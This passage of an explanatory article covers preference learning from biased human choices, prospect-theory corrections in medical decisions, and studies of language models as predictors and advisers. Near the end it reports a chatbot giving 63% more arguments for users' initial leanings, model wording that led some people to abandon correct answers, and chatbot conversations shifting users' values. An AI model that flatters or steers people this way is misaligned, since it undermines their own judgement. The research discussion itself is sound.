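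These results hold for any programming language in which basic operations have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the correct pair is considerably more complicated than the three in the table. It has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants, including details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. If this argument is right, a preference for simpler pairs would lead the machine away from the correct one.

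Solving this problem requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can derive from observation alone. One example is that people usually pursue their goals in reasonable ways. Humans must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person went wrong. "Normative" has a broader meaning here than in Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, because the assumptions have to distinguish mistakes from wants but need not describe an ideal agent. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for these assumptions to the philosopher David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is".

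### Learning the biases with some help

Shah and colleagues accepted this result and tested whether modest assumptions would be enough. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the anti-rational explanation, so they added a second assumption and tried two versions of it. In one, they gave the machine the true rewards for some of the tasks. In the other, they gave it none, but had it start from a nearly optimal planner and adjust that planner to fit the behaviour.

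Simulated people moved around mazes of 14 by 14 squares, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, and the other five were naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each of the six also had a version that chose with random noise, making twelve in all. A neural network learned how they planned and used this to infer the rewards. The score is how much a perfect planner would earn by relying on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

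| Model of the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a nearly optimal planner | 86.4% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network could only approximate planning. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact calculation scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximating planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases, but their detailed results are more mixed. The exact calculation beat the learned planners for all six noise-free simulated people, even though it had the wrong model of five of them. But it did worse than the learned planners for most of the noisy ones, and scored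 below 9% for two of them.

Without the starting assumption, the network inferred rewards that earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet it predicted behaviour better, getting 72% of the perfect planner's moves right in rearranged mazes, compared with 64% for the version with the assumption. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect, a model can describe behaviour well and still be nearly useless as an account of what someone wants.

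Later work found that imperfect or uncertain choices can sometimes reveal more about what people want than perfect ones. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell studied one-off choices between two options under uncertainty. For example, a doctor who treats patients only if they have at least a 20% chance of a disease implicitly judges a missed case to be four times as bad as a needless treatment. An observer could not learn this trade-off from the doctor's decisions about patients whose diagnosis is certain. Laidlaw and Russell proved that greater uncertainty makes such preferences easier to identify, and that under some conditions an observer can identify them exactly even if the person does not choose optimally.

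*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about their value. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. The observer can then tell which reward is larger, but only if they know the person is an optimist.

By 2026, researchers were still relaxing the standard assumptions one at a time. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as still assuming optimal behaviour plus noise, and adds attention to the model of how people plan. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on biases, including that of Evans and colleagues, treats a person's way of acting as fixed, and it considers people who are still finding out what they like.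 *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses bias in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to all such methods, so each must assume something about people that it cannot learn by watching them.

### Correcting the answer to a gamble

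Medical decision analysts face the same problem with much simpler data. In a standard gamble, an adviser asks someone to compare a chronic illness with a risky treatment. Suppose a woman is indifferent between living with the illness and having an operation with a 0.9 chance of full health and a 0.1 chance of death. If full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, expected utility theory implies that the illness has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.

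Prospect theory leads to a different reading. If she takes the sure outcome, with value *u*, as her reference point, full health is a gain of 1 − *u* and death is a loss of *u*. She weighs the probabilities with one function for gains, *w*⁺, and another for losses, *w*⁻, and multiplies losses by a number λ. Because she is indifferent, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

*w*⁺(*p*) · (1 − *u*) = λ · *w*⁻(1 − *p*) · *u*.

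Solving for *u* gives

*u* = *w*⁺(*p*) / (*w*⁺(*p*) + λ · *w*⁻(1 − *p*)).

For the weights, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used the function

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

They estimated γ as 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and λ as 2.25. These figures give the 0.9 chance of full health a weight of 0.712 and the 0.1 chance of death a weight of 0.170. The illness then has a value of 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or about 0.65.

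The difference affects the advice. Suppose the only operation available has a 0.75 chance of success. An adviser who believes the illness is worth 0.90 will recommend against the operation, while one who believes it is worth 0.65 will recommend having it. The woman would refuse, since she wanted a 0.9 chance.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed this type of correction for cases in which the adviser cannot resolve the biases by talking with the client. They tested it on two kinds of question that should give the same utilities but do not. In one, people name a probability, as the woman did. In the other, they name a sure outcome that is as good as a given gamble. The correction removed the discrepancy. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, give the formula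 above for questions like the woman's. In their experiment with 65 economics students, prospect theory improved on expected utility when one option was certain. When both options were gambles, expected utility was already consistent, so an adviser might avoid some of the trouble by asking clients to compare two gambles.

The figure of 0.65 is less certain than the formula. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates are medians from 25 graduate students who were paid a flat fee to choose between sums of money, and the woman may weigh probabilities and losses differently than they did.

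The correction also assumes that loss aversion is a mistake and not a value. Bleichrodt accepts this, holding that loss aversion and probability weighting are biases to avoid in prescriptive work because no theory that includes them seriously rivals expected utility as a norm. But the woman may care more about what she could lose than about what she could gain, and see nothing wrong with that. An adviser could respect this and correct only her probability weights. The operation would then be worth having if its chance of success were above 0.712 / (0.712 + 0.170), or about 0.81. This compromise resembles the position of Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, who were readier to correct probabilities than feelings. However, the woman has not misjudged the probability, because the adviser told her what it was.

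### Which preferences to serve

One answer is to serve the preferences that people reveal in their choices, as economists have often done since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s. This leaves the final decision to the person, which is appealing because an expert who overrules the woman's demand for a 0.9 chance may not understand her life. But people often regret what they do. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and a machine could predict every cigarette without learning of that wish. Choices can also conflict, as they did under the two framings in the lung cancer study.

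Serving corrected preferences would deal with some of these cases. It works best where people accept the correction, as they did when Tversky and Kahneman showed them that the two gambles most had chosen added up to a worse deal. Supporters can also point out that correction can bring different methods of measuring preferences into closer agreement. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, which asks how many years of full health would be as good as a longer life with an illness. After correction, the differences between the two methods disappeared for all three health states in the study.

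This agreement is evidence that prospect theory describes the answers well, but it does not show that the corrected numbers are what people really want. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this approach pictures a perfectly rational agent inside a fallible human being, whose preferences the economist recovers by removing psychological errors. But psychologists have not found such an agent, and there is no guarantee that someone with perfect information, attention and self-control would have consistent preferences. The objection is strong against correcting loss aversion, but weaker against correcting arithmetical errors, which people can recognise without any theory of an inner self.

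Another possibility is to let people's own reflection decide. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The system would act where these idealised wishes agreed. This lets people outgrow their present values and does not rely on an expert's list of biases. But reflection may not lead to a single answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's judgements of their own values depended on the order of the questions, and their judgements of what was rational sometimes changed after they heard an argument. Idealised wishes might therefore rarely agree, or their agreement might depend on how the system idealised them.

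In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) tested a correction for these biases in interviews with 150 members of the Dutch public. If someone considers 8 years of full health as good as 10 years with an illness, the usual method gives the illness a value of 0.80. If that person sees the two lost years as a loss, and weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains (λ = 2.25), the corrected value is 0.64. The interviewers let people reconsider the values that their answers implied. Those who changed them lowered them more often than they raised them, as the correction predicted, but usually by less than the correction did. They may have stayed too close to their first answers, or the correction may have gone too far. Lipman and colleagues could not tell which, and they doubted whether "true" utilities exist.

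If preferences are constructed, there may be no complete set of them to recover, by reflection or any other method. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target, because people have many values, some of which they cannot rank on a single scale, and because a reward function leaves out the reasons behind a choice. They would instead have an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. The system would then not have to invent a precise number for how much a person values something when the person has none. But people will disagree about the standards too, and any reasonable standard for an assistant would require it to pay attention to what its user wants, so the smoker's assistant would still have to decide whether to order more cigarettes.

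A system may not always have to choose between these positions. In the surgery example, it would recommend surgery under every reading of the woman's answer if the chance of success is above 0.90, and under none if the chance is below 0.65. Between those figures, the system could explain why the recommendations differ and ask whether she considers her aversion to loss a reason or would rather set it aside. Her answer might depend on how the system worded the question.

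## AI systems as predictors of human choice and as advisers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text, which produces a base model. They then train it to give responses that people approve of, which produces an aligned model, the kind that people talk to. Researchers use language models to predict what people will choose, which is a descriptive task, and the public uses them for advice, which is a prescriptive one.

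### Base and aligned models as predictors

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests whether alignment training makes a language model better or worse at predicting human choices. The study compared how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models, from 23 families, predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. Some people bargained over a shrinking sum of money, haggled over a price, or decided whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale. Others played ten rounds of a matrix game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

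Each model received the rules and the history of play up to the moment of decision. Shapira and colleagues took the probabilities it gave to the possible decision words and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, it predicted a 60% chance of acceptance. They compared the models in pairs, and the model whose predictions correlated better with people's decisions won. They excluded a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on decision words, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3.

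| Setting | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 valid comparisons in repeated games. They still won by about 5 to 1 when both models in a pair received the same prompt format. But aligned models won by 4.1 to 1 in one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. The same reversal appeared within the bargaining game, where aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round and base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

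Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that alignment training moves predictions towards behaviour that people endorse. In theory, training of this kind changes the base model's probability π₀(*x*) for an answer *x* according to the reward *r*(*x*) that the answer earns from raters:

π(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/*c*),

where *c* sets how closely the training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a base model gives a 40% chance that someone will accept a mean offer, and raters' approval makes the reward for accepting higher by 1. If *c* is 0.5, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the probability becomes 83%. If most people reject such offers out of spite, the aligned model now predicts them worse. In one-shot games and lotteries, where there is no history to retaliate against, people may stay closer to the textbook answer.

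The win counts give small and large leads equal weight. In bargaining, the base models' median lead was substantial, rising from 0.22 among the smallest models to 0.36 among the largest. In repeated matrix games it was only 0.04 to 0.11, although base models won 81 to 13. Even the winners were modest predictors, since no model reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation, and a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's choices.

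The pairs are not independent, because 32 of the 120 belong to one family, Qwen, so the significance tests probably overstate the certainty. The overall direction does not depend on the filters, since base models won 380 to 100 without them. The persuasion result is weaker, because only 36 pairs passed the filters and under some looser settings the base models' lead shrank to about 40 to 28, which could be chance.

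Another difficulty is that this explanation uses "normative" for both social approval and Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, but raters may well prefer cooperation. The explanation for repeated games relies on approval, while the evidence from one-shot games concerns equilibrium. In those games, the aligned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models' predictions and 0.62 for people's own choices. A shift towards equilibrium is not evidence of a shift towards approval. Shapira and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that one-shot games are common in the text on which developers train models.

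In Bell, Raiffa and Tversky's terms, both kinds of model are descriptive here, because the test is how well they fit people's behaviour. An aligned model that predicts repeated games badly is not a theory of ideal choice just because its errors lean towards behaviour that people approve of.

### Predicting people and choosing for oneself

Aligned models can also overestimate how much people calculate. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models from 2024 or earlier predicted choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the gamble of higher expected value (the average payoff in money), while people's choices correlated only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated 0.61 with people's choices. When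 GPT-4o was asked what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's choices than its predictions about people were.

Expected value is a stricter standard than expected utility. Someone who takes a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000 gives up $10 on average, but this may be rational if each extra dollar matters less than the last. So some of the choices the models failed to predict may not have been mistakes.

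People overestimate each other's rationality too. In a second task, the models ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings, which closely follow a model of noisy rationality. A language model can thus match people's expectations of one another and still mispredict their behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models to match expectations and to predict behaviour. Their results are compatible with the aligned models' success on lotteries, because a model's predictions can be too rational and still be more accurate than those of its base version.

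In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested how five models choose for themselves. Each scenario offered a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same expected value. In one, a coach picks tactics for the last two minutes of a championship game. The models played safe 89% of the time when the score was tied, but chose an all-out attack 86% of the time when the team was 15 points behind, as prospect theory would suggest. This shift toward risk was almost absent in a scenario about a business merger, and it reversed in one about careers, where the models were more cautious when facing a loss. The effect vanished when Payne gave two of the models the same choices in purely mathematical form.

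Payne concludes that models absorb these tendencies from language. However, his two versions differ in more than wording. In the lung cancer study, survival and mortality figures described the same prospects, whereas a team that is 15 points behind is in a different position from one that is level. The trailing team has little left to lose, so a gamble can have higher expected utility for it than a safer option with the same expected points.

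Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results when they gave language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. These results do not measure how well the models would predict a person's choice, since a model can predict answers that differ from the ones it gives.

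### How an adviser's wording changes decisions

An accurate adviser can still do harm by the way it presents its advice. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines rhetorical misalignment as the expected payoff lost because of a message's wording. This loss is *R*\* − *R*, where *R*\* is the expected payoff of a rational person who reads the model's message and *R* is the expected payoff of the actual reader.

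Suppose a treatment is worth 1 if it works and −1 if it fails, and declining it is worth 0. If it works 60% of the time, its expected payoff is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and a rational patient accepts. Alarming language might convince her that it works only 40% of the time, which would make it seem worth −0.2. Or she might believe the 60% but come to weigh failure 2.25 times as heavily, so that the treatment seems worth 0.6 − 2.25 × 0.4 = −0.3. Either way she declines, which counts as a loss of 0.2 under the definition. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky would want to treat the two cases differently. The false belief needs correcting, but the patient may stand by her fear of failure, in which case the model's payoffs were wrong.

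Cheng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a doctor who reads either that 70% of patients improve or that 30% suffer adverse effects. The example is faulty because a patient who does not improve has not necessarily suffered an adverse effect.

Their experiment used questions from the US medical licensing examination. The 162 participants, who reported medical training or clinical experience, answered each question, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Over 939 responses, accuracy against the examination's answer key rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged across the models, 2.81% of responses changed from right to wrong. One participant abandoned a correct answer after focusing on a phrase about the "disruption of normal cell cycle regulation". Another did so after reading that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, although the patient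 in the question heard well.

These cases suggest that emphasis matters, but the experiment did not isolate wording. The models differed in the information they gave as well as in their prose, and their answers were wrong in 35% of trials. Participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right. The second figure is more relevant, though some people might have changed their minds on a second look even without reading an analysis. Cheng and colleagues did hold the information constant in a further test, but they used language models in place of human decision makers. This is weak evidence about human readers because such models are sometimes poor predictors of people.

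Conversation can also affect what people care about. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 US adults reasoned about decisions, some of them in conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Those who talked with a chatbot gave more priority to personal concerns than a comparison group given non-interactive AI material, even though the chatbots' instructions did not mention values. The shift had weakened by the next task, as one would expect if people construct some preferences while they deliberate. Such influence is hard to judge because it changes people's priorities without giving them false beliefs.

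### Three designs for a decision aid

*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people and AI systems should decide together, cites Bell, Raiffa and Tversky's 1988 book and argues that designers build in assumptions about decision making, often without noticing. Designers with a normative view try to bring people closer to the optimal choice, so their systems recommend the best option or point out departures from it. Designers with a prescriptive view accept human limits and look for help that would improve a particular decision. Designers with a descriptive view start from the intuition and rules of thumb people already use, and build systems to support that judgement without replacing it.

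For a doctor choosing a treatment, the normative design might calculate each option's expected utility and recommend the treatment with the highest one. A prescriptive design might check whether the doctor is having trouble with the probabilities or with the patient's wishes, and help with that part. A descriptive design might bring up similar past cases, if that is how experienced doctors think.

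Turchi and colleagues use "descriptive" more loosely than the 1988 chapter does. A finding about how doctors think does not by itself imply that a tool should support that way of thinking. If a tool with any of the three designs is offered as help, the prescriptive test is whether people decide better with it. Turchi and colleagues would also count effects on people's autonomy, skills and satisfaction, which makes "better" harder to measure.

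### Whether AI advice improves decisions

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky had no randomised trial to show that their method helped. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports randomised trials of teaching people strategies found by computer. Participants moved a spider through a web in three steps, gaining or losing money at each. The amounts were hidden, and uncovering one cost $1. Since the largest sums lay at the end, the best strategy was to inspect the final destinations first and stop once the top prize was found. An algorithm derived this strategy by weighing the expected winnings against the cost of looking, a form of bounded optimality. An automated tutor then taught it by imposing a delay after each poor click and showing which click would have been better.

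People who had practised with the tutor scored 94.4 without its help, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is optimal. Those who had practised without feedback scored 77.0, and those who had received feedback only on their moves scored 73.5. The benefit carried over to a harder flight-planning task, even when people took it a day later. Better performance meant earning more money after subtracting the cost of clicks, and the experimenters had set both the prizes and that cost.

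Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, describe normative strategies as too demanding for everyday use and call their own prescriptive because they allow for people's limits. Their task came from a financial institution that had to choose among five projects using the opinions of six experts. The computed strategy was to ask the most reliable expert about the most important criterion, and to seek a second opinion only if that expert gave a top rating.

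In a trial with 301 people, those the tutor trained scored 0.33 standard deviations above random questioning, compared with 1.17 for the algorithm itself. People who practised without a tutor, or with one that gave random feedback, scored about the same as random questioning. The trained group seldom learned to seek the second opinion. The institution's own weights determined which projects counted as good, but Heindrich and Lieder estimated the cost of consulting an expert, and a different estimate could change which strategy was best.

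People can also learn from a machine by example. In Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, 1,155 participants chose paths through networks in which early losses led to larger gains. Only one of 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy of accepting early losses. In 15 other groups, three machine players took part in the first of five generations, and people in each later generation learned from a player in the previous one. The strategy survived to the final generation in nine of those groups. The researchers measured performance in points and designed the rules to penalise short-sighted play.

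Conversation with a general chatbot is closer to how most people get AI advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions drawn from 30 tasks and randomized whether they had a chatbot to talk to. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it led people with opposite leanings to make more similar choices. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain. On tasks that depended on people's own preferences, the study could not measure decision quality directly. People became more confident on both kinds of task, so their confidence is a poor proxy for decision quality.

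An adviser can help people decide without knowing the answer, by improving how they reach a decision. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision in which each member had some private information. In two thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. Of these groups, 56.5% chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of the rest. The experimenters defined the right candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and told participants so. A group counted as correct only if all three members agreed, and groups with the model were more likely to be unanimous, so some of the gain may reflect easier agreement.

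When no answer is known to be correct, people's liking for advice can be mistaken for evidence that it is good. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. People rated a chatbot's advice well above another person's. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave away the full £97 every time. As an adviser, it suggested £36.70 on average when it named a sum, almost the same as the human advisers. The researchers did not define a best donation, and a participant who was short of money might disagree with the charity about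 whether giving the full £97 was right.
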